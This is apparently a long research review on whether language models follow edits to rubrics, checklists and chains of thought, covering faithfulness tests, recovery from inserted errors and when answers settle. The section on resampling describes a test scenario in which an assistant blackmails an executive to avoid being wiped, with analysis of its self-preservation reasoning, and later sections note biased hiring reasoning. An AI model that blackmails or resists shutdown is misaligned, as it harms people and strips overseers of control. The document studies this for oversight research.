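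The strongest prompt added an average of about 3 points on rubrics and 6 on fact-checking across all twelve models. The last row probably reflects broken output, because the model's accuracy on fact-checking also fell to zero under that prompt, and guessing at random between two verdicts would be right about half the time.

Somov and colleagues conclude that instructions help little and inconsistently. That is fair for the models as a group, but the Qwen-3 32B result deserves more attention. Under the strongest prompt, its verdicts matched edited checklists in 84 percent of cases, as often as they matched its own checklists.

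### Passing the structure to a tool

The second remedy has an outside program do the last step instead of the model. After the rubric, the model writes a call that passes the list of true and false entries to the program, which counts them and outputs the final answer. Somov and colleagues then check whether the model passed on the edited list or a different one.

Across the eight models tested, most of the gaps between F_ID and F_Strong that remained with the tool were below 0.03. Fact-checking improved most, and no model's gap on that task was above 0.03 with the tool. Somov and colleagues give a starting gap of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, although their own table of prompts implies 0.41. The larger remaining gaps came from small models that had trouble writing the tool call. On rubrics, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B had one of 0.18.

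This arrangement is close to a concept bottleneck, because the program receives only the structure. It is also only as good as the structure, and the models' own structures were often wrong. The table gives average accuracy without any edits, in percent:

| Task | Answer only | Structure, then answer | Structure, then tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| Fact-checking | 82 | 59 | 50 |
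| Tables | 41 | 49 | 28 |
| Code tracing | – | 40 | 30 |

On three of the four tasks, the tool made unedited answers worse. Before, a model could write a bad query or trace and still reach the right answer from the input. The tool removes that rescue along with the unwanted bypass, so it makes most sense where someone actually checks the structure. (The first column leaves out the largest model, which barely affects the comparison.)

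The gain also depends on the tool's output being used as the final answer. In many systems, the model reads that output and then writes the answer itself, so it can still answer directly and ignore the tool. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined models that use tools for mathematics. For each of four models on each of four datasets, at least 15 percent of errors were cases where the tool was right but the model kept to its own reasoning. How often models ignore a tool's result also varies by subject. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), the median rate was 12.24 percent in finance and 0.68 percent in cybersecurity. One possible reason is that models already associate plausible figures with share prices and market values, and sometimes use these instead of what the tool returns.

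If a fixed rule produces the result, such as adding up a rubric's points, an engineer who knows the rule could send the corrected rubric directly to a program and leave the model out of the last step. But when no fixed rule derives a diagnosis from a checklist, the model has to make the final judgement with the patient's notes still in its context.

### Could the models not apply the rule, or did they bypass it?

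Somov and colleagues interpret the tool result mainly as evidence that the models would have followed the edited structure but could not work out its consequence in a single step, which the tool did for them. The other explanation is that the tool stopped the models from ignoring the structure and answering directly from the input. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the tool made both changes at once.

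There is good independent evidence that models of this kind fail at simple rules. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, without showing the responses. The models had to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise say that the scores did not decide it. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B wrongly named a winner in 26 percent of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. It had no response text to rely on instead of the scores, so this was not a bypass in the sense used here.

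These errors were also systematic. Pan and colleagues repeated the test with the two responses swapped. Across six models, 577 of the wrong choices were for the same response in both orders, and all 577 were for the response that won on more criteria, even though the instructions explicitly forbade deciding by majority.

With reasoning on, three models, including Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on a grid of every possible conflict. Somov and colleagues tested Qwen-3 without reasoning and with no room for working, so some of the failures they report, though not necessarily all, might well disappear when models can reason first, as they often can in practice. When Pan and colleagues used real pairs of responses on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, despite an explicit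 rule against doing so. It may have scored the criteria differently from the raters.

The bypass reading is much stronger for code tracing, and Somov and colleagues adopt it there. A model that can run a whole function can surely double a number. Yet the models best at running functions were among the least likely to use the edited trace, and their use of it recovered when they had to pass it to the tool.

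For fact-checking, the evidence looks mixed on whether models knew the rule for combining yes and no answers into a verdict. Qwen-3 32B closed its gap without the tool when only the wording changed, so it must have been able to work out the rule. But the instructions in the paper's appendix never state it. The worked examples in the prompt may make the rule clear, or a model may have to guess. The tool contains the rule, so some of its large effect on this task could come from supplying information that the model lacked.

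The explanation differs by task. It is mostly weak counting on rubrics, mostly bypass on code, and a mix of the two on fact-checking, where an unclear rule may also contribute.

### Training the model to follow edits

The third remedy changes the weights. Somov and colleagues built pairs of responses to the same edited structure, one that followed the edit and one that kept the answer suggested by the input. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another by minimising

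−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The response that follows the edit is y_w, and the one that doesn't is y_l. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l.

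| Model and task | F_ID before → after | F_Strong before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, rubrics | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, code tracing | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Qwen-3 8B, tables | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, rubrics | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, code tracing | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

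Qwen-3 8B's rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on rubrics is the best result, but its agreement with its own rubrics rose just as much. Among cases where the model's answer agreed with the rubric before the edit, 83 percent also agreed after it in the untrained model and 85 percent in the trained one. The model seems mainly to have become better at counting rubric items, whoever filled them in. That is useful to a teacher who adjusts a score, and it fits the view that counting was the main obstacle on this task. Llama-3.1 8B hardly improved on rubrics.

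Training raised Qwen-3 8B's fact-checking accuracy from 63 to 92 percent and made its verdicts consistent with its own checklists. But when someone edited a checklist, the verdict was no more likely to match the edited version than before training.

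## What happens when a sentence in a model's free-form reasoning is rewritten?

A rubric has a fixed rule that determines the correct grade after any edit. Free-form reasoning has no such rule, so researchers use looser tests. Some check only whether the answer changes, and others edit only sentences with an obvious consequence, such as the one where the model chooses option B.

### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

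Many of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Lanham, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model with 175 billion weights reason through multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

They first cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If the answer after the first of four sentences matches the answer after all four, the last three made no difference to it. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

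One question says that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of everyone owns at least four. When the 24 in the model's reasoning was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2 is slightly closer to 6. If the model had chosen 7.2, the test would have recorded no change, so multiple-choice answers can hide a mistake that the model carried into its calculation.

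The score for each test is the area over a curve. The curve plots how often the answer matches the original against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean they changed it more often.

| Dataset | Score, cutting short | Score, adding mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
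| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in school science, where it was right 96 percent of the time with or without reasoning. It did not depend on reasoning only where reasoning was useful. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. The scores for added mistakes probably overstate the model's dependence a little, because the model writes a new continuation after each mistake, which can end in a different answer by chance.

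Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which made the model no more accurate than answering directly. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, unlike in later experiments by von Recum and colleagues. The four-sentence chains in Lanham's experiments probably contained few of the expressions of doubt that paraphrasing removed in von Recum's.

In Lanham and colleagues' best-known result, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of one with 175 billion, on seven of the eight datasets. They concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully, and that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning matters. But this comparison only measures how often the answer with reasoning differs from the answer without it. When a model can already answer a question correctly, good reasoning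 won't change its answer, so the rate falls as models improve, even if they use their reasoning just as much when they need it.

### Does the answer follow the draft?

Newer *reasoning models* write much longer chains of thought, in which they revise earlier steps and change approach, and then a separate answer that may include its own explanation. Many learn this through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In these models, an edit can fail either because the rest of the reasoning doesn't change or because the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

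*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately in six open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 88 general-knowledge questions (from MMLU).

A test of the draft inserts a step that misstates the answer options, either by shifting the labels by one or by altering the option the model had chosen. A model passes if it openly rejects the step and keeps its conclusion, or accepts the step and changes its conclusion to match. In one failure, the model QwQ was about to choose "B) 19%" when the inserted step moved 19% to C. QwQ did not comment on the new labels and still answered "B) 19%".

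Average pass rates ranged from 46 to 58 percent on the science questions and from 49 to 68 percent on general knowledge. They were usually higher when the inserted step began "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in" instead of "Let me check the options again". With the labels moved, QwQ's rate on the science questions rose from 40 to 69 percent. Higher pass rates don't necessarily mean that models obey announced corrections, because a model also passes if it openly rejects the correction. The two versions also differ in how much authority they claim, as well as in whether they interrupt the reasoning.

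To test the answer stage, Xiong and colleagues added a new conclusion to the end of a finished draft. The *direct* version simply stated a wrong option as the final answer, while the *plausible* version gave a reason for it. They then measured how often the model's answer matched the new conclusion, both when the model could explain itself first and when it had to answer immediately. The table shows the results for four models on the science questions, in percent:

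| Model | Direct, with explanation | Direct, immediate | Plausible, with explanation | Plausible, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 23 | 77 | 20 | 39 |
| R1-32B | 17 | 40 | 43 | 63 |
| OR1 (R1-32B with more reinforcement learning) | 15 | 24 | 28 | 54 |
| QwQ | 17 | 12 | 21 | 28 |

In most cases, a model was more likely to abandon the new conclusion when it could explain itself. The extra reinforcement learning in OR1 had a similar effect. Averaged over the four conditions, the match rate fell from 41 percent for R1-32B to 30 percent for OR1 on the science questions, and from 82 to 50 percent on general knowledge.

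However, a model with a low match rate may still have used its draft, because only the last lines had changed and everything before them still supported the old answer. QwQ gave the same answer with and without an explanation 84 percent of the time, yet it seldom adopted the new conclusion. It may have relied on the question or on the rest of the draft.

Most of these figures also come from drafts that other models had written. When the four R1 models worked from their own drafts on the science questions, they followed the new conclusions more often. The average for the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 46 to 59 percent.

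### Open and silent recovery

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used a longer insertion. They had OpenAI's model o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, and placed it at the start of the reasoning of twelve open models. They counted an output as faithful if it met two conditions:

- *Stance consistency*: the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or the model says what was wrong when it changes course. This must hold both with and without the inserted argument.
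- *Causal influence*: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of either the model's own reasoning or its answer.

By this standard, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1 percent for Magistral-Small to 73.3 percent for Qwen3-32B. It averaged 24 percent on code, 28 percent on mathematics and 70 percent on legal questions. Han and colleagues think this is because a model solving a mathematics problem has to fix an error to reach a result, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas either side of a legal question can be defended.

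The definition counts some open corrections as unfaithful. Suppose a model writes "that argument misreads the table", explains why, and returns to its original answer. Neither conclusion has changed, so the output lacks causal influence and counts as unfaithful. Xiong and colleagues would accept the same behaviour because the model corrects the argument openly. Most failures in Han and colleagues' results involved inconsistency, so this problem does not explain the overall figure of 49.7 percent, but that figure does not measure how often models secretly ignored their reasoning.

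Reinforcement learning lowered the scores here too. Adding it after ordinary training on worked examples reduced the faithful share from 60 to 46 percent in one family of models and from 61 to 51 percent in another.

Han and colleagues could not run the same test on closed models, whose providers often check that nobody has altered the reasoning. When the researchers put the flawed argument in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said. The evidence on edited reasoning therefore comes mostly from open models, which are weaker than the best closed ones.

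### Most models recover from harmful edits

Someone who only wants the right answer may not care whether a model announces its recovery. Von Recum and colleagues measured recovery in this sense with nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They edited each model's own correct reasoning at points 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the way through, in seven ways:

- adding a correct step written by another model
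- paraphrasing everything so far
- scattering random characters through a step
- replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding an invented mathematical fact
- replacing a step with the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic

After each edit, the model wrote eight continuations, and the case counted as a recovery if at least five reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time, and the smallest did worst. Early edits did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps, when they could reason after each one.

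The recovery rate depends much more on which model continues the reasoning after the edit than on which model began it. When QwQ continued an opening written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate was 97 percent. When the smaller model continued QwQ's opening, the rate was 67 percent, hardly better than the 65 percent when it continued its own.

Expressions of doubt seem to help with this *self-repair*. They became much more common right after an edit and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. They were also slightly more frequent in runs that ended correctly, although harder cases could produce both more doubt and more errors. Von Recum and colleagues therefore tested doubt directly on logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after the edit. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by only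 about one point or less when it was a wrong step or an invented fact. Many of the cases with wrong steps or invented facts had little room for improvement, but there is still little direct evidence that doubt helps models catch false claims.

Recovering from a wrong step also made the rest of the reasoning 9 to 32 percent longer in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about four times as much extra text after any edit, even one that added a correct step, so the error itself was probably not the cause.

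Models can also recover from an error without expressing doubt. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the R1 family gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of school arithmetic problems while the inserted error remained in their reasoning. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. Jia and Mu found the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which did not have this kind of training. It silently bypassed the error in 94.5 percent of its continuations on school arithmetic and corrected it openly in 1.6 percent.

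Agents that act over many steps may recover less well. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), giving an agent the late steps of a failed attempt as its starting point cut its success rate to 12 percent or less in some environments.

None of this directly measures what happens when someone corrects a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues damaged correct reasoning, so most of the earlier text still supported the right answer. After a real mistake, the earlier text may support the wrong one. A model might use a true replacement sentence, or it might write "Wait" and return to the error. We can't tell from these results which is more common.

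A direct test would start from wrong solutions and could choose the edit as *InT* (2026) does, by having a model find the first serious error that later steps do not fix and propose a replacement step. The replacement may come before the error, so that the reasoning never reaches it. To measure the effect of the correction, one would have the original model continue many times from the replacement and many times from its own step, then compare how often it reaches the right answer in each case.

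### When a deleted idea comes back

Running both versions many times matters because a reasoning model can continue the same text in many ways. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) account for this with a method they call *resampling*. They keep the text up to a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the outcomes.

Macar and colleagues' main example is a test scenario from Anthropic in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's email. Alex learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing Kyle. Macar and colleagues took four open reasoning models, collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail, and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

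The *importance* of a sentence S is the difference between two sets of outcomes:

importance(S) = D(outcomes when a different sentence replaces S, outcomes when S stays)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The outcomes are six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. A replacement counts as different if a language model that compares sentences scores its similarity to S below the median.

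By this measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. But a model can write the same idea again a few lines after a sentence is removed, so Macar and colleagues also measured *resilience*. After removing a sentence, they searched the new continuation for its closest match. If the match was close enough, they resampled from that point and searched again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the content never came back.

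Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would roughly correspond to a change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 53 percent. Inserting extra sentences about survival also had almost no effect.

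Sentences that set out a plan scored higher, but this is less informative than it seems. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, so selecting such continuations almost guarantees a difference. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, especially since the labelling instructions put plans that stressed survival in that group, which should have raised its score.

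Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences justify the blackmail after the fact instead of causing it. They also caution that the result is not definitive about self-preservation in general, which seems right. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt whichever sentence is removed, and a plan to make Kyle cancel the wipe already implies the wish to avoid it, so the model can still arrive at blackmail without the stated motive.

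### Sentences the model could have written itself

Macar and colleagues then tried to prevent blackmail, and whistleblowing in a similar scenario, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise encouraged the model to reconsider.

Some insertions were *off-policy*, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. These were handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in a different context. For *on-policy* insertions, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences from the existing text, then kept those close in meaning to the one they wanted.

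The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they reduced the rate to zero. The pattern was similar when Macar and colleagues chose positions at random instead of choosing the most important ones.

One explanation is that an off-policy sentence reads like an interruption, so the model ignores it or soon returns to its earlier line of thought. Macar and colleagues looked for this in the text immediately around each insertion. They also repeated the test on mathematics problems:

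| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Mathematics: ignored (%) | Mathematics: plan changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| On-policy | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences still changed the immediate plan almost as often as on-policy ones, but they had little effect on the final blackmail rate. Either the changes didn't last, or the new plans were no better. In one example that fits the second possibility, after the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", a model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered exposing his behaviour to get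 him removed.

An on-policy insertion had a better result than the handwritten one. The model had been speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After the sentence "However, that's speculative" was inserted, the model moved on to writing to the board about the risks of replacing Alex. Like the handwritten sentence, this one expresses doubt, but it also names a specific weakness in the preceding idea.

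Comparisons between on-policy and handwritten sentences may be confounded, because the sentences can differ in how specific they are and whether they hint at what to do next, as well as in how well they fit the surrounding reasoning. Selecting sentences by similarity does not remove these differences. For instance, one sentence classed as a "pause" was "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which is already a new plan. If such a sentence prevents blackmail, the effect may come from the new plan rather than the pause.

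Macar and colleagues had an agent compose sentences while it could see the probabilities the model assigned to the words, and these sentences still worked less well than on-policy ones. Probable wording therefore isn't enough, but this result doesn't show whether on-policy sentences work better because they fit more naturally or because they contain useful extra content. To find out, one could rewrite each on-policy sentence in someone else's style while keeping all of its content. If the effect remained, the content would be responsible. One could also compare each expression of doubt with an equally natural sentence from the same point that expresses no doubt.

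In the mathematics results, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often, which is a further reason not to treat on-policy edits as generally stronger. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. That would help people who correct facts or calculations, because the model might never write the true sentence itself, and then no on-policy version exists.

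### When no single sentence is wrong

Sometimes the problem is spread across the whole chain of thought. Macar and colleagues tested a model on exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

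They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the question included a hint.

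The gradual rise is weaker evidence about the hint than about the text, because any chain that leads to B, including one written without a hint, would probably push the model towards B when transplanted. But it does show that the bias can pass through the written reasoning even when it contains no obviously false sentence to correct.

Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black woman or a White man. On average, differences in the kinds of sentence in the reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Each kind of sentence had a small effect. Noting that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage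 points in one case. The largest effect, 7.5 points, came from the harmless reminder "But the question is whether he should be interviewed".

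## When in the reasoning does a correction come too late?

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of sentences, and the model's answer may settle long before the last one. Correcting a false sentence near the end may therefore have no effect on the answer. Researchers have measured in some detail how early the answer settles, but they have tested much less often whether corrections made after that point fail.

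### Asking for the answer early

The usual test is *forced early answering*, in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence. At each cut, the experimenter adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records the model's answer and its probability. A chain of n sentences gives n + 1 answers, including the one the model gives with no reasoning.

Here is an invented series for a question with options A to D and eight sentences of reasoning:

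| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | B | C | C | B | B | B | B | B |
| Its probability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Let aᵢ be the forced answer after i sentences. The *commitment point* is the earliest place after which the preferred answer no longer changes:

c = min { i : aⱼ = aₙ for every j ≥ i }

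In the example c = 4, because the model switches from C to B after the fourth sentence and never switches back. At that point B has a probability of only 0.50, however, and most of the confidence arrives one sentence later. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for that jump instead. If pᵢ is the probability of the preferred answer after i sentences, their boundary is

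i* = the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

which here is 5, where the probability rises by 0.45. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first place where the model can give the correct answer. If B is correct, that is after sentence 1, even though the model then prefers C for two sentences.

The choice of definition for the commitment point matters because the chains that need correcting are the ones heading for a wrong answer. Under the definition in *Drop the Act*, a chain that never produces the correct answer has no commitment point.

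### The answer often settles within one sentence

Scalena and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. When gpt-oss-20b solved competition mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level.

The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. It came 13 to 23 percent of the way through a Gemma model's reasoning and 43 to 68 percent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world also settled on its next action about halfway through its reasoning.

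In many chains, the models made confident guesses before the jump that they later dropped, and these chains were more than twice as long as the others. After the jump, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but in every chain, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

To see whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 and asked for the answer again:

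| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before the boundary (%) | Answer unchanged, edits after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

This comparison favours their conclusion, because when they changed the early numbers they also removed everything after the boundary, so no later text could make up for the damage. They left the early reasoning intact when they changed the late numbers. Even so, changing half of the late numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the later text as having "little to no impact".

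All the chains in this study also came from problems where reasoning had made the model more confident in the correct answer, so the results show only when a model settles on a right answer. It may settle on a wrong one earlier or later.

### Some answers settle before the reasoning starts

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They trained a probe on the model's activations, forced it to answer early, and had a second model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached a conclusion. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B.

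On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the second model could not identify the answer until later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the gap as the average difference between how fast the probe improves and how fast the second model does. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable gap remained even on the harder questions.

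In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's estimate for its eventual answer was above 90 percent from the beginning. By contrast, on a question about Python 3, the probe's estimate reached 90 percent for an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's estimate changed.

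Someone watching a model in real time can't identify a commitment point, because it depends on what the model writes afterwards. As the Python case shows, an answer at 90 percent can still change in response to one true sentence.

Scalena and colleagues dispute that difficulty is the main factor and find that model family has a stronger effect. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would remove most of the easy recall questions.

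Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers at the last token before the reasoning begins. They used five models of 1.5 to 9 billion weights without special training in reasoning, and four sets of two-choice questions. Their probe is simply a difference between two averages:

w = (mean activation before "yes" answers) − (mean activation before "no" answers)

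The score is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Every model scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most, scores were between 0.69 and 0.88.

Cox and colleagues then added multiples of w to the activations while the models wrote. This changed the answer more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions, and the models sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". They also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the steering may have biased the answer directly without changing an earlier decision. Steering had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

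### Which steps carry the answer?

A chain can also contain idle steps before the commitment point and useful ones after it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore score each step separately. The title refers to the moments when a model stops to check its own solution. They make small changes to the numbers in a step, in the steps before it, or in both, and then force an answer. If y* is the answer after the full, unedited reasoning, the score combines two differences:

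necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose the step is a final check. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the probability of y* from 0.96 to 0.95. When the earlier steps are altered, altering the check lowers it from 0.50 to 0.10. These invented figures give a necessity of 0.01, a sufficiency of 0.40 and a score of 0.205. Forced early answering alone would suggest that the check has almost no effect, but the check can still strongly affect the answer when the text before it is wrong.

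Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores *decorative*. On competition mathematics, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the Nemotron model's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Decorative and useful steps alternated within the same chain. Later steps scored higher on average, probably because of the sufficiency term. Late steps often restate a result, so they can supply the answer when earlier numbers are wrong. The higher scores therefore probably don't contradict the view that the second half of the chain has no effect on the answer.

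A late correction creates much the same situation, with a true step following false ones, so this finding is mildly encouraging for overseers. But Zhao and colleagues also found cases where the model did not use a correct check and continued from the altered numbers before it. Steering the activations at those checks to make the model use them corrected about 51 percent of such cases at best.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, cut the reasoning off at steps that seemed to come after the model had committed to an answer. Across nine open models, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the activations at each step and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The estimate and the text agreed on only 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches, the estimate barely changed while the model kept writing.

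Cutting a chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting the same chain at a random step. But a random cut often falls before the model has worked out the answer, so the gain may mostly show that the method finds places where the answer is already available. In a second, more convincing test, replacing the text of the suspected steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

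### An idle step does not prove that a correction would fail

Forced early answering shows that the model's own next sentence, r, often makes no difference to the answer y:

P(y | reasoning so far, r) ≈ P(y | reasoning so far)

The claim that a correction would come too late is about a different sentence, the true claim m* that someone inserts:

P(y | reasoning so far, m*) ≈ P(y | reasoning so far)

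After a model commits to an answer, the sentences it writes mostly agree with that answer, so a stable probability doesn't imply that a correction would have no effect. In the backup example, an agent that has written "The backup is complete" might write ten more sentences while choosing a command, with the probability of deletion at 0.95 throughout. That doesn't show how the agent would respond to "The backup is not complete".

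Cox and colleagues found a counterexample using anachronism questions. Their probe could predict a model's answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, and replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20 percent of answers. But when they supplied reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The models often followed the supplied reasoning even though they usually didn't need reasoning to reach their original answer.

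Those edits were corruptions, which models tend to follow more readily than corrections, and the models were small. Still, the result shows that an early answer can change.

Text placed later can also have more influence on the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model followed a wrong answer 59 percent of the time when it was the final step of the reasoning, but only about 2 percent of the time when the same answer appeared in a header before the question. A late edit to the stated conclusion can therefore be very effective, at least when the model answers immediately afterwards. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, such edits usually had less effect when the model wrote an explanation before answering.

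### Experiments that insert text early and late

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) compares the effects of inserting a sentence at different points in a model's reasoning. The researchers inserted "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" in a 32-billion-parameter model from the R1 family that, without it, refused fewer than 20 percent of harmful requests. Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. Inserting it in the middle or towards the end had less effect.

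*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* argues that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has followed a bad path. A sentence inserted late also has less remaining reasoning to influence, which could make it less effective even if the reasoning were no harder to redirect. The inserted sentence also differs from a correction because it reminds the model how to behave rather than changing a claim about the world.

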